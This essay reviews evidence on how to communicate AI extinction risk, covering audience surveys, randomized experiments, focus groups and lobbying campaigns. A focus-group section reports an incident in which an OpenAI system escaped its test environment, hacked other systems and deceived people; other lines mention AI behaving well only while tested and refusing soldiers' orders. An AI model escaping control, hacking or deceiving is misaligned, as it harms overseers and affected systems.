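At the Harvard event on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In surveys before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

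About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up only one range.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
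|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 15 people who had heard only a little are the closest to newcomers. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1 in 512, so random variation is a poor explanation.

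It is harder to rule out other explanations without a control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give him the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the topic. Someone who found the argument surprising might have decided that she hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

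Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of them had changed their mind, the average rise including them would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. They would have needed to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% of them agreed before it started that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The newcomers' initial estimates were not clearly different from everyone else's. They had heard few of the arguments but already gave catastrophe roughly even odds, so the claim that it was probable was fairly close to what they believed. Someone who starts at 2% might respond quite differently to the same talk.

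Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, and Kestin ran the discussion, so both had reasons to want the event to look successful. This probably matters less than the missing control group, since they used the same questions both times and reported that the experts moved the other way. Still, their study isn't an independent evaluation. It also measured opinions on the same evening, and even a respected source's influence can fade considerably within weeks.

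### Articles and videos about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of these risks, ran a similar test on people who had not come to hear a speaker. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. She divided them among ten surveys of 50 people, each built around one article or video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before they read or watched the item to 20.3% afterwards.

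These people started much lower than the Harvard audience and moved by about the same number of points. There was again no control group, and Georgiadis asked the question immediately before and after, so participants could easily guess what she was looking for. For her other main measure, participants named and ranked three possible causes of extinction, and she counted them as more aware if AI was new to their list or ranked higher afterward. On average, 40% met that standard. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI will think of AI more easily, whether or not the video convinced them. She also counted how many people raised their percentage estimate, but she grouped people whose estimates fell with those whose estimates didn't change, so that count couldn't show whether an item had backfired.

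A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning did especially well, and readers disagreed about why. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain it. Jakub Kraus pointed out that a CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had an unremarkable effect, while most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat. The video may have worked because Barrat explained the subject well. With 50 people for each item, both explanations are guesses, but Kraus's comparison is a good reason not to assume that Hawking's fame made the difference.

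The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes an April 2023 follow-up that tested seven items on 350 Americans. The largest increase, 11 percentage points, followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would probably kill everyone on Earth. Reports from CNBC and CNN produced increases of about 9 points, and another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, produced about 4. Barten directs the Observatory, so it apparently didn't skew the results in its own favor.

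Yudkowsky's lead may be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a margin of error of about 6 points. His article's lead over the CNBC report is well within that, and its lead over the other *Time* article is barely outside it. On a separate scale of concern from 0 to 10, each *Time* article raised the average by 1.3, slightly less than an *Economist* item did. The study is some evidence that a very strong claim need not put readers off, but it doesn't show that the strongest claim works best.

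The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80% of participants who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* trusted the source, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the Fox video raised estimates of extinction risk by about 8 points, roughly as much as *The Economist* did, and the two *Time* articles had very different effects. Different people also saw different content, so trust in the outlet is only one of many possible explanations for the results.

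In a smaller test by the advocate Noah Wilson, participants spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra compares humanity to a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell which candidates are honest. Afterwards, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These results are encouraging, but asking people whether an article changed their mind can lead them to say it did.

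### Comparisons with a control group

Two larger studies avoided several of these problems by comparing readers with a randomly chosen control group.

In *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-risk?*, Johanna reports a study for a master's dissertation at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three read articles explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One article focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The articles differed in tone, but all three made a fairly strong claim.

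The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Compared with the control group, the frightening article cut the share of readers who called the existential risk "extremely low" to a third and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. But readers found it less credible, which appeared to limit its effect.

The articles' effects also depended on the policy. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. Johanna found that people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which may be why the hopeful article did well on the agency question. A campaigner who wants regulation might therefore describe the danger in full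 and spend as much time on what governments can do. The evidence is thin because the study used only one article for each tone, and the articles could have differed in other ways. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Critics of extinction warnings worry that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner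 of *The New York Times*.

The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The earlier experiments took place in February and May 2024, and the last took place in June with 4,800 Americans.

| Participants' rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
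| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both increases in the top row remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, as did the earlier increase of 0.18 in the second row. The fall of 0.42 would be the best evidence of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't recur in the larger experiment. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

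This is the strongest of the studies so far, and it suggests that a speaker who mentions extinction won't usually make listeners care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. However, it measured individual opinions right after people saw a few headlines. The experiments weren't designed to test how newspapers divide their space or governments their budgets, which critics also worry about and which can change without any reader becoming less concerned.

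Concern about present harms also depends on how a speaker describes them. In a 2023 experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the problem's scale. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only entirely hypothetical one, so a future danger can be vivid if the reader can picture someone suffering from it.

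None of the stories involved an AI system escaping human control, where the speaker would first have to explain how someone became a victim. Wider research also suggests that any effect will be modest. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 22 experiments in 2016 on whether people help one identified victim more than an anonymous one, they found a correlation of only 0.05, and the largest studies found almost no effect. The Seismic survey, in which storytelling did poorly, does not necessarily contradict the result for these stories, because it used a sentence about an AI therapist, while the longer versions of these stories gave readers time to care about the person in them.

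### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk did so badly. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid AI progress implausible. They also engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The third explanation draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by holding more firmly to their existing view of the world. If so, "everyone dies" may catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the message. The researchers call their application of these theories to AI "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence for it.

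Their own ranking fits the explanation based on death poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, but they did better than the ones about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, even though people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If reminders of death were the main problem, we'd expect these messages to do badly too.

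The researchers also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing public opinion. They argue that viewers could relate to it because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but it concerns familiarity rather than reminders of death, since the film must have reminded viewers of their own deaths at least as forcefully as an article about AI would. If unfamiliarity is the obstacle, a speaker can try to make the danger easier to picture and would have less reason to avoid the subject.

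Johanna's experiment comes closest to directly testing whether a frightening message provokes denial. If the frightening article had done so, more readers should have called the risk extremely low, but fewer did. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks. The Rethink Priorities follow-up on the extinction statement provides weaker evidence. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, but people in denial might also say that.

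Research on other subjects gives little support to the idea that frightening messages backfire. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on such messages, mostly about health, and found that they generally worked and did not reliably backfire under any circumstances. They worked better when they included advice on what to do. Richard Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a well-known terror management experiment, and reported in 2022 that thinking about death made little or no difference to how people defended their worldview.

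Some people might avoid the subject before they hear any argument. None of these experiments could detect that, because the researchers paid participants to read. Data on internet searches might show it. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023 but stayed very low, and an international summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news of deaths linked to chatbots, especially in August 2025, when searches for "AI regulation" also jumped. They conclude that stories about personal tragedies, unlike warnings about extinction, create public interest in regulation.

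The comparison between the phrases is shaky. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one very large peak makes everything else look flat. Someone who heard about the extinction statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI risk" instead. People can also search for a news story without wanting a law.

The link to regulation is weaker still. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, but only the last peak coincided with a marked rise in searches for "AI regulation", and something else that month may have contributed to the rise. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. Their data also end a year before most Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so people's indifference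 in 2025 was not a fixed trait.

### Starting with present harms and building up

Most of these studies tested a single message, but the modest-claim tactic uses a sequence of messages. The research firm Engagious tested such a sequence in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like or dislike.

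Engagious expected that talking about current problems would earn the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, which would then lead to the case for regulation. The script for the first groups, held on July 28 and 29, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make the catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Participants supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, though many regarded the catastrophe as conjecture.

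Starting with modest claims wasn't enough, even with famous endorsers to help with the next step. The opening problems, such as jobs, data centres and privacy, had little to do with AI escaping human control, and Engagious needed a better way to connect them than endorsements.

By the second round, on August 13 and 20, much more was known about the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that risks which had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real. The recommended order is therefore current problems, the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes and then specific regulations.

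This is one of the most relevant findings for a speaker, but it is less well documented than most. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, who commissioned the work or how much the scores changed. Besides replacing the executives' warnings with the incident, the second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and called AI dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people dumber. A better test would have randomly assigned groups in the same week to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged. The result suggests that a real event persuades sceptical conservatives better than an executive does, but the other changes may explain part of the difference.

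The admission about science fiction led participants in the second round to begin mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The films may have helped them understand an event they had just learned was real, although speakers usually worry that films make the idea sound silly.

### Why both results can be true

The Seismic survey and the Harvard study would conflict only if they had asked the same question of similar people.

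| | Seismic survey | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A weighted national sample | People who chose to attend |
| Exposure | Single sentences | About an hour |
| What people heard | 18 messages on six themes | One case, with objections and answers |
| Measure | Which message was most or least compelling | Estimated chance of catastrophe |

The length of exposure may explain a lot. A one-sentence test puts claims about extinction at a disadvantage because, unlike claims about jobs, they need explanation. The Harvard audience heard a mechanism explained, could raise objections and listened to the answers. Wilson's participants and the Observatory's spent only a few minutes with an explanation, and most of the evidence suggests that their estimates or concern rose too. The Harvard result is therefore less likely to have depended entirely on its audience.

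The choice of audience probably mattered too. Trippenbach and colleagues divided the public into segments and identified one, the "World Guardians", as unusually promising for campaigners. Its members tend to be older and better off, follow the news, sign petitions and worry about society more than about their own jobs. People who attend public lectures may resemble them. Extinction can therefore rank last in a national average even if a large minority would be willing to listen to the full argument.

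Both outcomes can also occur in the same person. A woman who always picks the message about her children's safety over the one about extinction might hear Soares speak and raise her estimate of catastrophe from 50% to 70%. She might still choose the message about her children the next morning, because believing a danger is likely is different from caring about it most. Polls show that most voters who expect AI to cause extinction don't rank it among their top issues.

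The Seismic ranking, which favours jobs and children, is the more useful evidence for a campaigner with one line on a billboard. Someone with an hour and a willing audience has better reason to follow the Harvard example and explain the strong claim. Most conversations with newcomers fall somewhere between these cases, because the listener hasn't agreed to a lecture but can ask what the speaker means.

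## How modest claims backfire, and the case for stating the full concern

A listener may agree with a modest claim but do nothing about it, or deal with the small problem without considering the larger one. She may feel cheated when she learns what the speaker really believes, or decide that anyone who expected a catastrophe would sound more alarmed. Some campaigners think these drawbacks are serious enough that they should drop the tactic and say from the start how bad they think things are.

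### Agreement without action

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that his conversations often ended in agreement, but that even people who thought AI safety was a really big problem and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they did. Readers of Aryeh Englander's *On presenting the case for AI risk* saw the same problem with his approach. One had also found that people readily accept the case when it starts from current systems, but knew of nobody outside effective altruism who had acted on it. Another suspected that the message was so close to what engineers already thought that it gave them no reason to act differently.

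Englander replied, without giving figures, that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects, and that his talks encouraged a culture of safety.

The modest opening may not be to blame. A doctoral student has to publish, and Hobbhahn found that students knew a move into AI safety could harm their careers. A stronger claim wouldn't remove that career risk, though it might persuade a student to accept it. Strong claims can end in inaction too. Most voters who expect extinction don't put AI among their top issues. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls a British parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical next steps much earlier.

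People who agree can also be useful without changing careers. Academics review papers, award grants and teach the next generation, so Hobbhahn thinks it matters whether they regard AI safety as reasonable or as science fiction paid for by billionaires. One of Englander's readers saw some value in people who are merely glad that somebody else is working on the problem, but often wanted a particular action, for which general approval wasn't enough.

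Nobody seems to have compared what listeners do after a modest opening with what they do after a strong one. Arkose named the most serious risks directly, and many of the people it called reported getting more involved. But they were already far more interested than the doctoral students who came to Hobbhahn's poster, so we can learn little about the openings by comparing the two groups.

### Acting on the smaller problem

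A listener who does act may choose the wrong problem. One of Englander's readers imagined a company whose staff care about AI safety but have heard only about present-day harms, so they set up a team to work on algorithmic bias. This is a gain if the company would otherwise have had no safety team, but it may be a loss if the company would have hired people to study what happens inside its models. The reader also worried about moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse. A company might take more risks because it has a safety team.

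The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than it once seemed. Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2015 and found an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but a 2019 reanalysis by Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott suggested that much or all of this effect might be due to journals preferring to publish positive results.

There is better evidence for a related problem. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on support for a carbon tax. Support for the tax fell when they also offered people a painless measure, which enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. People apparently hoped that the painless measure would be enough. The drop disappeared when the researchers explained how little that measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People still liked the painless measure even then.

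As a precaution, a speaker who starts with chatbot failures can support better product testing and also say what it leaves unsolved. For instance, testing might catch a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice but miss a system capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Some of Hobbhahn's listeners made a subtler form of the same mistake by relabelling their existing research as safety work. A vague introduction makes this easy, because if "AI safety" means preventing any failure of any AI system, almost everyone who makes software more reliable is already doing it. Many of the people he met thought the term referred to fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

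Hobbhahn recommends pointing out the relabelling politely, but the speaker should be careful because some of the overlap is real. He also found that academics had written a good deal about making systems robust and understandable, and that some of this work was exactly what he needed. The speaker could ask whether the researcher's results would still be useful for a system much more capable than today's.

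### When a gradual introduction misleads

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a dishonest way of arguing after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was useful land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a fortified mound beside it. People lived in the bailey and ran to the motte when someone attacked. Similarly, the arguer promotes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when a critic objects, then returns to the bold claim once the critic has gone.

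For example, a campaigner might demand a worldwide ban on AI, claiming it will kill everyone. When someone asks for evidence, he replies that he is only saying AI systems fail in unexpected ways, which nobody can deny. The next day he demands the ban again. He is acting as if he had defended the claim that AI will kill everyone, when he has defended only the modest one.

A gradual introduction starts with the modest claim, the motte, and moves on to larger ones. This can be honest if the speaker makes clear that each claim is new and gives new reasons for it. If she says, "You agreed that chatbots fail, so you must agree that we should stop," she is treating agreement with a small claim as agreement with a large one. Vague words can cause the same confusion by accident. Soares points out that "extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next.

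Misleading by omission is harder to identify. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) argue that people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably gives others false ones. They were thinking of people in AI safety who privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. On this definition, a speaker who fears extinction but talks to a lawmaker only about bioweapons is lying if the lawmaker predictably concludes that bioweapons are the speaker's main worry.

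Many readers thought this stretched the word "lie" too far. A follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, reports one objection that lies of omission can't be lies, since we have to add "of omission". Another critic pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if omission were already lying.

The definition also seems too demanding for a first conversation. Nobody can explain everything in ten minutes, so a newcomer will predictably leave with some false beliefs. Eli Tyre, commenting on the essay by Leahy and Alfour, suggested a narrower rule. He thought many people in AI policy said true things while leaving out what sounded extreme, but he called this lying only when someone asked about the risk of an AI takeover and the answer implied a lower risk than the speaker believed.

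Even this rule can be hard to apply. Another commenter accused Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, of breaking it when he told a Senate hearing that the question was very difficult and that he didn't know. Others thought he had taken the question to be about when such risks might arrive. He may also simply not have known the answer.

The speaker's reason for leaving something out may be a better guide to whether the omission is acceptable. If she doesn't mention extinction because she has only five minutes, she has nothing to hide and can explain why she left it out, but if she omits it because the listener would refuse her request if he knew its purpose, she is using his ignorance against him. Hobbhahn's practice of not raising extinction unless asked seems acceptable by this standard, provided he answers fully when someone does ask.

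Research on negotiation suggests that a listener who has been misled won't care much whether the statements were technically true. In 2017 Todd Rogers and colleagues studied "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. Negotiators who paltered tended to excuse themselves because what they said was true, but their counterparts felt deceived, especially when they had asked a direct question. Paltering often helped negotiators at first, but it damaged their reputations when the other side found out.

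A listener can easily find out what a speaker on AI risk has written elsewhere. García Martínez therefore advises campaigners to give every political party the same message, because lawmakers will notice if it changes. A speaker can still start with different examples for different people, as long as she would be comfortable if they told each other what she said.

### Judging the danger by the speaker's mildness

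In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker bill might have become law. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He notes that Senator Ted Cruz said AI regulation would put America behind China, and that J. D. Vance said it would protect big companies from new competitors. He takes these remarks as a sign that politicians didn't understand the bill was about extinction.

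Soares thinks the bill itself encouraged the misunderstanding, because supporters who believed that everyone was going to die would be expected to ask for more than annual safety reports. He says this looks "fishy", and that people notice. The reasoning is sensible, though his summary makes the bill sound weaker than it was. The bill would also have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down.

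Suppose a lawmaker thinks a campaigner is equally likely to expect a catastrophe or to want only a better-run industry. If 20% of campaigners who expect a catastrophe would ask for annual reports, and 80% of those who want only a better-run industry would, then the request should lower his probability that this campaigner expects a catastrophe from 50% to 20%.

These figures are invented, and they don't account for bargaining. Lawmakers know that lobbyists ask for what they think they can get, so a mild bill may be weak evidence of how worried its supporters are. A friend at dinner isn't bargaining, so if she sounds only slightly concerned, the listener has more reason to believe that is how she feels.

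Listeners can also learn from what a speaker does. In a 2018 study of a campaign to install solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported that organisers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. People worried about AI often act in ways that seem to contradict what they say. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Soares that because so many of them work at AI companies, it is hard for them to convey how crazy the situation seems, and that their disputes with each other are a much smaller problem.

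Shlegeris also doubted that a stronger bill would have done better. He asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have. Soares conceded that he wasn't sure. He recalled predicting that his version would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have distorted his memory. If his memory is right, the two men disagree less about whether a stronger bill would have passed than about the bill's purpose.

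### The argument for plain speaking

Soares thinks people underestimate how well others will take the full concern, because they confuse their own embarrassment with the listener's likely reaction. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he worried about much bigger things, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could begin within three years.

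Soares argues that talking about a lesser danger also has drawbacks. It takes up time the official could have given to the main one. It can lose allies who share the speaker's fear of superintelligence but dislike her views on the lesser danger. And if she comes back next year to say that everyone may die, the official may wonder why she didn't mention it before.

Soares's advice is about what to say, and he explicitly allows for politeness. A speaker can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain her reasons another time, and work with him on other matters. The advice also doesn't require making the strongest claim. One reader who disagrees with Soares about many things endorsed his point about shame, and suggested that someone might say without embarrassment that there is a real threat and society should do more about it. On this reading, speaking plainly means saying what one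 believes, which for many people is fairly moderate.

A seemingly cautious alternative is to say that even a tiny chance of extinction would matter because the stakes are so high. Philosophers call an exploitative version of this argument Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if you refuse. Commenters on Soares's essay noted that people hear such arguments regularly and have learned to ignore them. Hobbhahn got the same reaction from academics when he opened with extinction. Soares replies that people who think the danger is substantial shouldn't make this argument, because it misstates their view. A speaker who thinks the chance is 20% would do better to say so and explain why.

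The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted plain speaking as policy in 2024. MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and in its communications strategy it gives three reasons for saying so bluntly. The first is that many other organisations already offer a diluted message, although MIRI says many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. The second is that audiences are tired of political manipulation and can recognise it. The third is that no government would take such drastic action without understanding why, so a milder message couldn't achieve MIRI's goal even if everybody accepted it.

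The last reason depends on the goal, because someone who wants independent testing of AI models doesn't need voters to believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Most Americans already support such testing standards. MIRI itself also makes a less dramatic request, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so they could halt development later. It acknowledges that it may get fewer invitations in the short term because it is blunt, that it may be making mistakes, and that the effects of its articles and interviews are hard to measure.

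Leahy and Alfour also argue that politicians and journalists judge what is extreme partly by what experts say in public. If many experts privately want to stop but each publicly supports something milder, those who call for a stop look like a fringe, which makes other experts more reluctant to join them. The Center for AI Safety intended its one-sentence statement to solve a similar problem.

However, this argument assumes that Leahy and Alfour know what other people privately believe. They accused the researcher Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence" about stopping. He replied that he had never hidden his views and often said the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. Another commenter put the chance of disaster at about 35% but thought that well-enforced safety policies could bring it below 5%, so he could sincerely prefer them to a pause.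 One critic noted that accusing people with sincerely moderate views of lying also makes it nearly impossible to keep discussing the question with them.

### Blunt claims with famous supporters

Advocates of plain speaking still rely heavily on endorsements. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what he knows that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and most cited researchers don't. This may silence the listener without persuading him, and one who has heard of Yann LeCun can cite him in reply. Soares's main new evidence in 2025 also consisted of endorsements, of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

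When they asked for endorsements, he says, most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, didn't reply. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some officials praised the book privately. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Nearly all the people they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, thought the subject important, and most endorsed the book.

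The campaigner explains how he chose his endorsers, which is unusual and useful. But five out of seven is a small sample, and the true rate among similar professionals could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. The endorsers also had the chance to read a whole book, so their praise is poor evidence of how a newcomer would react to one alarming sentence. The elected officials who praised the book only in private may have known something about what their voters would accept.

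ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament is a better test, because lawmakers had to put their names to something. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says she doesn't open by asserting that AI could cause extinction, because she would then have to prove it herself and lacks the authority to do so. She first shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, tells them who Hinton and Bengio are, and then explains what worries these people. She also warns against mentioning systems that scheme or escape before explaining how AI works.

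Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed, and by February 2026 there were over 100 supporters. But the text is milder than that word suggests, because a lawmaker can support it without saying that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority and that superintelligence would compromise security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

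ControlAI also moved to stronger claims gradually. García Martínez writes that as lawmakers came to understand the issue, her team could focus more on the case for prohibiting superintelligence. This looks much like the modest-claim tactic, except that ControlAI mentioned extinction in the first meeting.

Social proof seems to have driven much of the campaign's later growth. About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers briefed became supporters, which is about 23 people. The campaign then gained at least 77 more, while García Martínez gave only about 60 further introductory briefings. Some of the new supporters may have heard an earlier briefing or met one of her colleagues, but she says growth sped up after the first 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing others and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. ControlAI now tells lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States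 about its British supporters.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an evaluation on a forum for effective altruists, counted 125 signatories in sixteen months and judged the campaign, which had a staff of about three, among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Its data on the campaign came from ControlAI, and it did not compare the campaign with one by a similar team that avoided the word "extinction". Such a comparison would be difficult, because even if García Martínez had randomly shown one of two texts to each of the 126 parliamentarians she briefed directly, she could have reliably detected only a difference in support of at least about 24 percentage points.

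Signatures are also an early step. ControlAI (2026) called 2026 the year to turn its British momentum into concrete policy, and reported in March that a supporter had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. So plain speaking, too, can win a lot of agreement before it leads to much action.

The advocates are less independent of each other than they may seem. Leahy, who co-wrote the essay on lying, is now the US director of ControlAI, and Soares and Yudkowsky have both helped lead MIRI. They all believed in plain speaking before they collected their evidence. García Martínez says that when feedback concerns a core message, she needs much more of it before she reconsiders. That kept her going through discouraging early advice, but it would also make her slow to notice if the advice was right.

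A little evidence comes from outside these groups. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 that turned to existential fears. Lawmakers there also raised concerns about chatbots handling sensitive government data, AI-generated pornography, and AI systems refusing to let soldiers use lethal force. So at least some American lawmakers will discuss catastrophe with colleagues, along with problems a campaigner might consider small.

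On the other side, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were talking more about extinction. The survey doesn't show that the campaigners caused the fall, and the result is hard to reconcile with American polls in which concern about AI stayed level or rose. The article also grants that ControlAI used extinction successfully with parliamentarians. It objects to opening with extinction, whereas García Martínez opens with who is worried.

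### False alarms

A speaker who makes a strong claim may also lose credibility if nothing happens. In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. Critics often mention GPT-2, an early language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019. OpenAI was worried about misuse such as misinformation, but people now remember the episode as a failed prediction of doom.

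How much credibility a speaker should lose depends on what she predicted. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is right or that there is no danger. If the speaker claimed a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, five years without one should lower the listener's confidence in her from 50% to about 25%. If she claimed a 1% chance each year, his confidence should fall only to 49%.

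A claim can therefore be extreme about the outcome and still avoid this objection. Soares and Yudkowsky say what would happen if somebody built superhuman AI, so years without it are not evidence against their claim. But no listener can check the claim in advance, so it can't gain credibility that way either. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly call that forecast a failure before 2043.

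But the public may not keep track of such conditions. People who hear "AI could kill us all" every year may remember only that it hasn't. Proposals for regulation can add to this impression. In 2023 some campaigners suggested strict rules for models no larger than ones that companies had already released. Such rules are easy to ridicule once the models prove harmless, even though a rule against a possible danger isn't a prediction of disaster.

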